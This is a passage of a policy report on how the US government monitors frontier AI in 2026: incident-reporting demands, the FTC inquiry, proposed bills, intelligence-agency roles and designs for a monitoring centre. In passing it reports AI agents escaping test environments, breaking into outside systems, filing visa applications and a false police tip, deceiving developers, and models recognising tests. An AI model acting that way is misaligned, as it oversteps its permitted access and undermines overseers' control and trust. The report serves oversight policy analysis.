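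Ten days later, after hearing about the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force went much further, saying that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and prevent a repeat. It said this process was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

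The task force's statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, cites no law. In it, the task force refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the developers and says it expects them to honour their obligations, but officials can't enforce a voluntary agreement in court. The statement doesn't define an incident, specify how many hours developers have to report one, or set a penalty.

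The Commerce Department could have used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to demand incident reports. Without such a demand, a developer would not break the law merely by ignoring the statement. It might still comply, because the department had shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days in June.

The head of the task force, Jay Clayton, seemed to accept on 17 October that the legal duty did not yet exist. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also said that companies are responsible if their agents hack a website. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had 120 days to make its recommendations. If that period began when Trump created the task force on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027.

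The task force first met on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, it agreed to create ways for developers to send early warnings and regular notices of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo against Anthropic, in charge of designing the process.

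### What would count as an incident

The voluntary guide that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October gives developers a clearer definition than the task force did. It defines a control incident as an agent breaching its operator's controls without being instructed to, even if this affects nobody outside the company. Actions caused mainly by an attacker's instructions do not count, because the agent is then being manipulated rather than breaching the controls by itself. The guide also asks companies to share near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

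Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. The police tip is less clear. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden submitting ordinary forms. A company could argue that the model had broken no limit. Under that reading, a developer with careless instructions would have fewer incidents to report than one with strict instructions. Counting any unauthorised effect on an outsider as an incident would avoid this problem.

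On 12 November the task force returned to the subject. According to the broadcaster CNA, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. CNA also noted that companies had often disclosed break-ins by AI agents weeks or months late. By the end of November, the administration had not announced a binding standard.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has legal authority that the task force lacks. It opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation covered unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. Such investigations can end in civil penalties. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the inquiry to scrutiny of incidents that the companies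 had not previously disclosed.

In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency reportedly also planned to seek testimony from top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew.

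These subpoenas could give officials a fuller account of the summer's incidents than the companies' blog posts did. But they concern past events and don't require developers to report new ones. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Its case will depend on showing that consumers were harmed or deceived, which would be difficult for an escape that affected only another company's servers.

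### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a federal duty before the attack on Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates it to 25 June. The AI Incident Reporting Act would work as follows, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*:

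1. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose a significant risk to national security or public safety.
2. The developer of such a model would report within seven days of discovering dangerous activity, and add details as it learned more.
3. For the most serious cases, Commerce would notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.
4. Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, subject to protections for sensitive information.

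The bill would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights and any attempt by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown. Unlike the laws in California and New York, it would require them to report a theft even if it had not led to death or injury. Developers would also have to report evidence of certain abilities, such as a model's ability to speed up AI development by itself. This would give the government information about recursive self-improvement that it would not get from a law covering only incidents. Fines could reach $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

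The bill would have made little difference to the timing of the summer's disclosures. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, and Anthropic published its first three break-ins after six days, both within the seven-day limit. A report on the police tip would have been due on 5 October, two days before Anthropic told the police. But the small model that wrote the tip might not have been on Commerce's list, and the dangers the bill describes don't clearly include a false tip.

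Under the bill, Anthropic would have had to report its April break-ins to the government if Commerce had designated the models and judged the activity dangerous enough. Officials could then have asked other developers to check their tests.

A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require incident reports, along with plans for managing severe risks and reviews by independent organisations. It belongs to a package that would displace some state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December. None of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in a Democratic-controlled House.

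### The information-sharing law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell each other and the government about cyber threats by protecting them from some lawsuits. According to CNA, it also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules. The act is separate from the federal agency CISA, which has the same initials.

After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim could use these protections to share technical signs of the intrusion so that others could check their own systems. This could help victims who haven't noticed an attack, as two of Anthropic's hadn't. But the law doesn't require anyone to share. It deals with cyber threats and defences, so it would probably not cover a report about a model that filled in the wrong form or deceived its developer without attacking a computer.

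The law was due to expire in September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the current extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence policy bill that would renew the law through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. Thirty-five business associations support this, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

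The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the defence bill by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the 2015 law, also insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech.

The law was still in force at the end of November. Congress could renew both it and the Defense Production Act in the next stopgap funding bill. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described that bill as inevitable, and it might run until 31 March. If the law lapsed, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have more reason to make them wait.

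### How quickly companies should report

The events after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July are the best evidence for quick reporting. Anthropic started looking two days later and found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since the spring. If Anthropic had discovered and reported the April incident promptly, OpenAI might have tightened its tests before July. This is speculative, because Anthropic's models had reached the internet through an open connection while OpenAI's had broken out of isolation, but the warning would have taken little effort.

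Prompt notice also helps victims. An organisation can't change stolen passwords or look for other damage until it knows about the break-in.

If companies had to report every suspicion immediately, officials would receive many false alarms. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six were part of the three incidents. If monitoring software caught all six but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs, it would produce 141 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alerts would be real.

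A short check by the developer's staff would remove many of these. Anthropic identified its three incidents within about a day of starting its review, so a deadline of one to three days after a credible alert looks practical. But if an attack is still in progress, the developer should shut down the agent and warn the target immediately, even if it isn't sure what is happening.

First reports will sometimes be wrong, so a duty to report early needs a duty to correct the report later, as Moran's bill would provide. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). Its later assessment found two recurring alignment problems: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic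 also agreed to let METR investigate independently for at least eight weeks.

The October statement demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", but a detailed public account could expose a weakness before the victim had repaired it. Anthropic withheld some records from its July report to protect the organisations affected. It would be safer to tell the victim and the government first, then publish once the victim has had time to make repairs. Publication would need a deadline, or a company could use the victim's safety as an excuse to stay silent.

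Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Developers already face this risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, a day before the FTC's subpoenas became public. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the task force publicly called them a "fraudulent" use of government systems.

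The FTC's chairman also co-chairs the task force, which planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. A developer that sends the task force a frank report may therefore be giving evidence to the agency investigating it. A narrow version of the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed could limit the use of a prompt report as evidence while leaving companies liable for the harm. According to CNA, the task force discussed at its November meeting how banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but the published account mentions no such protection for AI developers.

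## How monitoring bodies work with defence and intelligence agencies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the US government has changed more than once whom a developer should contact if it wants to report an incident or a worrying test result. At first a civilian testing centre had the lead. By October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) was deciding which models qualified for early government access, and the head of the intelligence agencies was running the White House task force on AI.

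### A civilian lead, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was to run voluntary, unclassified tests of unreleased models' ability to act autonomously and to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

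Other agencies would run classified tests in parallel. The NSA had 120 days to develop a quick way to measure how much a model could help an attacker break into computers. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model for safety to send its results to the institute within 30 days of finishing. If a model could do serious harm to the public, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. Developers would therefore normally hear from the institute alone, which would know what the other agencies had found. The institute would also report to the president at least once a year.

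A testing task force called TRAINS followed in November. The institute chaired it, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to work together on designing tests and attacking models to find weaknesses. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

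President Trump left the memorandum in force for his first 16 months back in office. His commerce secretary renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, recommended that CAISI lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It also recommended that CAISI assess foreign rivals' models. The plan only made recommendations, so it gave CAISI no new legal powers.

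### The shift to the NSA in June 2026

The Commerce Department helped design the early-access framework under Executive Order 14409, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the department when deciding which models are covered, according to the text in the Federal Register.

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that replaced Biden's. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention CAISI. The 30-day rule for sharing test results and the instruction that developers should have one main contact lapsed with the old memorandum. The new one withdrew the policy that the testing task force had been set up to carry out, but did not expressly abolish the task force.

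The memorandum replaced the single contact by directing the War and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October. The partners could share intelligence on threats, test models together, help to vet staff and strengthen the security of data centres. One aim was to stop "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The memorandum was more specific than Biden's about what developers would get in return for cooperating. But agencies had to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so four or five offices could approach the same developer without coordinating.

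The memorandum also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. A civilian testing centre can buy or download a Chinese model and test it, but can't find out what a Chinese developer is training in secret.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the order and the memorandum as a turn to a more "custodial" approach. That is a fair description of the order, but much of the memorandum is about getting the newest models to soldiers and intelligence analysts sooner rather than overseeing the companies that make them.

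### What remained of the civilian centre

When CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, it had a small budget of $10 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it also had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as acting director since then.

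Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the claim rests on the former officials' word. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. An informal arrangement is worrying mainly because it leaves no record of who asked for a change to a finding. A formal reporting line would make such requests easier to trace.

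### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its head, Jay Clayton, had been Director of National Intelligence for two months. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes his career as a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has experience making companies disclose information, but none in AI research.

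His three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President Vance and the secretaries of war and the Treasury among the members. Outlook India reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

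According to the charter the Journal described, the force will review the risks of AI and how companies already report hacks and other incidents to the government, then recommend improvements agencies could make under existing law. Officials told the newspaper that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. The report is due around 1 February 2027, after which the president can extend the force or hand its work to an agency.

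The force is a committee of senior officials who also have other jobs. It has no laboratory, so it has to rely on the NSA, CAISI or the companies for anything technical. So far it has contributed to monitoring by demanding that developers disclose incidents. It matters because a warning that reaches Clayton can reach the president the same day.

### How a warning would travel

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can write working attacks on a controller that water companies use to run their pumps. The NSA, the military, the water companies and the developer would all need to know, but they couldn't all receive the same document.

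The result starts out unclassified. Under the general rules on secrecy, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. CAISI's own report could qualify, but the developer's records of the same behaviour normally would not, because they belong to the developer. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information on their design even if a private company produces it. This is one reason the Energy Department handles the testing of AI models for nuclear risks.

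CAISSI sends its result to the NSA, whose analysts notice that a foreign military unit has been probing the same controller. The combined finding is secret because its release would show the foreign unit that someone is watching. Military commanders can read it on their classified networks and check the water supply at their bases.

Most water companies have nobody with a security clearance, which makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. The NSA therefore writes a "tear line" version of its report that leaves out how the agency learned of the flaw. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, can send this version to every water company in the country. It might include only the controller's flaw and the fix operators should install.

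The developer needs more detail than that, including which abilities worry the NSA and whether the foreign unit has been using its models. A few of its employees may hold clearances and can read the full finding in a secure room, but they can't repeat it to the engineers who maintain the model's safeguards. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects clearances for company staff to stay slow and limited to US citizens, and suggests one-time briefings for people who need a particular secret. Even so, a cleared manager might have to tell a team to block certain requests without explaining why, and the team would probably do a worse job.

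Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute would have been responsible for warning the developer. In 2026, either CAISSI could do so under its testing agreement or the NSA could through one of the new partnerships, but each could assume that the other had already done it. The June memorandum sets no deadline for passing on such a warning.

A warning might also not arrive because the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, sometimes keeps a software flaw secret in order to use it. It reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until someone stole the tool that relied on it. The tool became public in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An interagency committee now weighs whether to disclose such flaws, and it will have many more to consider as AI models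 find them by the thousand.

### The clearinghouse and the proposed fusion centre

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

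When a company or researcher submits a flaw found by an AI model, Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. A report that meets CISA's requirements becomes a case on VINCE, the agency's existing system for telling software makers about flaws before the public hears of them (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.

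Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. At the launch, the administration had not said who would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). The White House also declined to name the companies taking part (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government was promising too much, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

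Companies that share through Gold Eagle hope to rely on the 2015 information-sharing law. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists the law's protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims and action by regulators, but advises companies to check whether it covers everything they plan to do. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired, as it may in December.

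Gold Eagle is of limited use for monitoring frontier AI because it collects flaws in ordinary software, and a report of a flaw need not reveal much about the model that found it. A sudden rise in difficult discoveries would be a useful hint that some model had improved. But the clearinghouse is not meant for incidents in progress, and it would receive no information about a model that deceived its developer or gave good advice on growing a virus.

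Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants an "AI Threat Fusion Center" to deal with these more secret dangers. A fusion centre is an office where several agencies, sometimes with companies, pool and analyse information about threats. Hers would start with biological weapons. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she accepts that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

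Companies would use the centre to report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and signs of foreign spying. Intelligence agencies would tell the companies what real attackers were trying to do, so that the companies could aim their safeguards at likely threats. Staff from both sides would work in the same secure building, test models on classified computers and rehearse for a crisis.

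| | Gold Eagle | AI threat fusion centre |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Operating since July 2026 | Proposal |
| Home | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Undecided |
| Subject | Flaws in ordinary software | Misuse of AI, beginning with biological weapons |
| What companies send | Flaws that AI models find | Suspicious use, test findings, signs of foreign spying |
| What companies get | Checked reports and fixes | Classified threat intelligence and tear-line summaries |
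| Legal protection | The 2015 law, where it applies | New safe harbours, some of which may need an act of Congress |

Hersman identifies a legal problem that few other proposals discuss. Export controls may cover a test result that would help someone build a weapon. A developer that sends it to the wrong person, such as a foreign colleague, could face civil or criminal penalties, so its lawyers may tell it to send nothing. Competitors that pool information also risk an antitrust case. The centre she proposes would combine anonymous data from several companies internally, so the companies would never exchange it directly.

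The firewall she proposes would stop regulators and prosecutors from using what companies shared, but developers would need to trust it. That trust would be hard to win after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. A promise from the fusion centre would not bind either agency, so Congress would probably have to write the firewall into law.

She would also keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. This would protect privacy, but an analyst who saw someone planning to grow a pathogen would want to know who it was. The centre would have to refer the case to the FBI, which could seek a warrant.

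### What intelligence agencies may collect at home

Intelligence agencies work under tighter rules than civilian testers, which can ask an American company almost anything and accept whatever it offers. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police and subpoena powers, so it could not send a developer the kind of demand for information that section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows.

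Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs all the US intelligence agencies. It counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about such persons only in certain categories and under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The categories include foreign intelligence and information given with consent. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

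Training a model in the United States is a domestic activity, so the NSA could not lawfully spy on an American developer just to track its progress on a new model, though it could accept a briefing. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, an agency generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An employee stealing model weights for a foreign government might meet that test, but the company itself normally would not.

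Users abroad have much less protection. Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each person. Agencies can also pick up Americans' messages to those foreigners. It is less clear how far section 702 covers conversations with a chatbot, which involve no second person.

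Developers also can't share their users' conversations with the government as freely as their own test results. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what email and cloud companies may voluntarily give the government, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. If the Act covers AI chats, as seems likely, a developer could report a user trying to poison a reservoir but could not volunteer a month of ordinary conversations for the NSA to search.

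Rules on keeping information matter as much as rules on collecting it. Hersman recommends the National Counterterrorism Center as a model because it has written procedures for handling Americans' data, but those procedures have changed. Until 2012, the centre generally had 180 days to decide whether data on Americans was related to terrorism. The Attorney General then approved guidelines that allowed up to five years. Strict limits on an AI fusion centre could be loosened in the same way unless Congress put them in a statute.

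The intelligence committees of both houses of Congress and the agencies' own inspectors general oversee this work, mostly in secret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board publishes some of its reviews, but Congress tasked it with examining counter-terrorism, which might not include AI monitoring. It also lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its Democratic members. The June memorandum requires agencies to respect privacy law and holds their heads responsible, but it creates no right that a company or user could enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this language "lip service".

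### The British arrangement

Britain's lead tester is still a civilian body, the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the science and technology department. It works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Associated Press figures imply that the institute has about $80 million a year, enough to employ people whose views developers want to hear.

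Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of an intelligence agency, but it publishes advice and warns companies about attacks. British intelligence agencies need a warrant to intercept communications or hack into a company's computers. A minister issues the warrant and, except in urgent cases, a judicial commissioner must approve it first. An independent commissioner and a committee of Parliament oversee the agencies.

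Britain's arrangement suggests that a civilian tester can use secret intelligence without reporting to the agencies that collect it. It can't simply be copied, though, because most frontier developers are American and the AI Security Institute has access to their models by consent.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported. In a statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

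Such a channel could be most useful for preventing mistaken blame. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US military. The US government could use the channel to correct them quickly, but it would first have to know whose agents they were. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to recognise that the agents were its own. Chinese officials might be no better informed if the agents were Chinese, because China's rules do not clearly require a developer to report a model that misbehaves before release.

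The message would also be subject to the same secrecy rules as any other warning. If the NSA had traced the agents by watching Chinese networks, officials would have to decide within hours how much to admit to a rival. Sharing the facts would be much easier if they came from the developer, and another government could check them.

### Whether intelligence agencies should lead

The best argument for putting intelligence agencies in charge is that they hold information nobody else has. Testers need to know which attacks foreign states can already carry out to judge how much a model would add. Some tests also have to stay secret, because a good set of questions about biological weapons is a guide to what matters in making them. The NSA has the secure computers and cleared staff for this work, and CAISSI can't build its own on $10 million a year.

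Speed is a weak argument for using intelligence agencies. Most of the delay in the incidents of 2026 came before the developers had noticed anything, so the agencies' night staff and direct lines to the president would have saved a few days at most.

Secrecy harms the quality of the work as well as democracy, because outside researchers can't find the mistakes in a classified test. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The intelligence agencies have little reason to study a model that harms ordinary users without threatening the state.

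The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the War Department, a major customer that wants powerful models quickly and with few restrictions. The June memorandum says that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It tells the department and the intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They can make exceptions of up to a year at a time for testing and sharing threat intelligence. A department that needs a model for an operation may not want its own testers to find a reason for delay. Emil Michael's role in designing the incident-reporting process creates a similar conflict.

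This may also make companies less frank. Clayton wants a dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive", according to MeriTalk, but he also wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". Few companies are candid with a government that polices them, buys from them and can shut down their product. Foreign customers might also hesitate to use an American developer's products if they thought it was passing information about them to the NSA.

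These objections apply much more to the lead role than to the classified tests. The 2024 memorandum let the NSA and the Energy Department test for the dangers they understood, while a civilian office dealt with developers and collected the results. That division still looks sensible, but CAISSI would need substantial rebuilding before it could take back the lead.

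## Proposals for a standing monitoring centre and a defined emergency power, 2025 and 2026

Most American designs for a monitoring centre build on CAISI (now CAISSI), because it already has testing agreements with five developers. But its budget is only $10 million a year, and it depends on companies' consent. The designs would give it more money or a bigger role, but they differ on whether companies should have to answer its questions.

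### Who would run the centre

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers published by the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks for the whole government. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group to coordinate agencies, plan for emergencies and report regularly to Congress.

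Egan and colleagues expected companies to share less as openness became a greater disadvantage to them. They proposed that officials write a plan for compulsory reporting and testing and keep it ready in case the voluntary approach failed, but they didn't ask Congress to compel reporting at once.

Such a plan would have been useful in October 2026, when the Super Intelligence Force made its vague demand for incident reports. But a plan takes effect only when someone uses a legal power to carry it out, and officials may not admit that voluntary sharing has failed until after a serious incident.

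Earlier in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposed an enlarged centre called CAISI+, with secure computing facilities for testing advanced models. The group estimated that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, focuses on AI that automates AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" such research. IFP suggests an if-then rule under which officials would decide in advance which activities are dangerous and at what level. If a developer passed that level, officials would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research.

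IFP proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. Half of that money could employ 140 people at $300,000 each. They would need to track how fast research is going inside each company, because nobody can apply an if-then rule without knowing that.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require pre-release testing, but the testers could only recommend changes, and federal law would displace state laws on the same risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* judged OpenAI's proposals less detailed and less explicit about limits than those of Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups criticised this general approach in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They didn't name OpenAI, but they wanted the government to set binding standards and opposed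 giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The second objection is hard for OpenAI to answer, because its blueprint would replace state laws with testing that leads only to recommendations.

The Great American AI Act began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. The revision would also create an Office of AI Security, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the trade blog Bureau of AI.

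| Design | Host | Main job | Information | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | CAISI, with a White House working group | Lead on AI risks | Voluntary reports and whistleblowers | Compulsory reporting held in reserve |
| IFP | CAISI | Understand automated AI research and advise officials | Company reports, incidents, intelligence on foreign developers | New transparency law |
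| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Test models before release | The models, and incidents after deployment | Compulsory testing; recommendations only |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Office of AI Security | Oversee frontier developers | Risk plans, independent reviews, incidents and near misses | Reporting duties with civil penalties |

Funding will not quickly increase the number of AI experts. House Republicans have proposed a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from universities, companies and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A monitoring centre would compete for many of the same people.

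### What a centre could follow continuously

Data centre operators already measure electricity and chip use, so sending officials daily totals would cost little, though checking those totals would cost more. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing, and wants CAISI and industry to build a data centre whose use outsiders can verify.

A developer can greatly expand its AI research without increasing its total electricity use. If it moved 40,000 of its 100,000 chips from serving customers to running AI research, its electricity bill might change little, so officials would need to know what the chips were being used for. California's expert panel has therefore recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

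A developer could run a fixed set of automated tests on each new internal version of a model and send the scores within a day or so. Tests that need human experts would take weeks and cost much more. Scores can mislead if the model has trained on similar questions or recognises that it is being tested.

Different measures can also give conflicting results. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest its Mythos models started a faster trend, while independent tests by Epoch showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A centre that received only the developer's scores would have had only the evidence of acceleration.

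Each week, a company could calculate the share of its research done by AI from its computing records and code changes. This would add little cost once officials had agreed on a definition, but agreeing on one would be difficult. IFP divides AI research into engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, and "research taste", or choosing experiments worth doing. AI could write nearly all the code while people still made every important choice.

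The relationship between this share and the speed of research isn't a straight line either. Say AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that part instantly. The rest still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast:

- at 60%, research could go up to 2.5 times as fast;
- at 90%, up to 10 times;
- at 95%, up to 20 times.

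A five-point rise near the top therefore matters more than a thirty-point rise lower down, and small measurement errors near the top also matter more. These figures are upper limits because experiments still take computing time, and IFP accepts that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

**Incident feeds.** The California panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Automatic alerts from a developer's monitoring software could arrive within minutes, but the centre would need staff day and night to sort them. A rise in reports might mean that models were behaving worse or that the developer had started searching for incidents more thoroughly. The revised FRONTIER Act would reportedly include civil penalties for near misses. If the penalties applied to near misses themselves, and not only to hiding them, developers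 would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

Evaluators inside AI companies could learn of a change the same day, as could the resident inspectors proposed in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that evaluators have "employee-like access". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that an earlier draft bill, which Anthropic shared with members of Congress, would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent serious risk.

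Placing four evaluators at each of five developers would cost about $8 million a year at $400,000 per evaluator, or four fifths of CAISSI's budget. The evaluators might also grow too friendly with their hosts. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work. The California panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. That would help with the commercial pressure, but an evaluator who had spent two years in the same office might still judge colleagues too leniently.

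### The emergency powers proposed in November 2026

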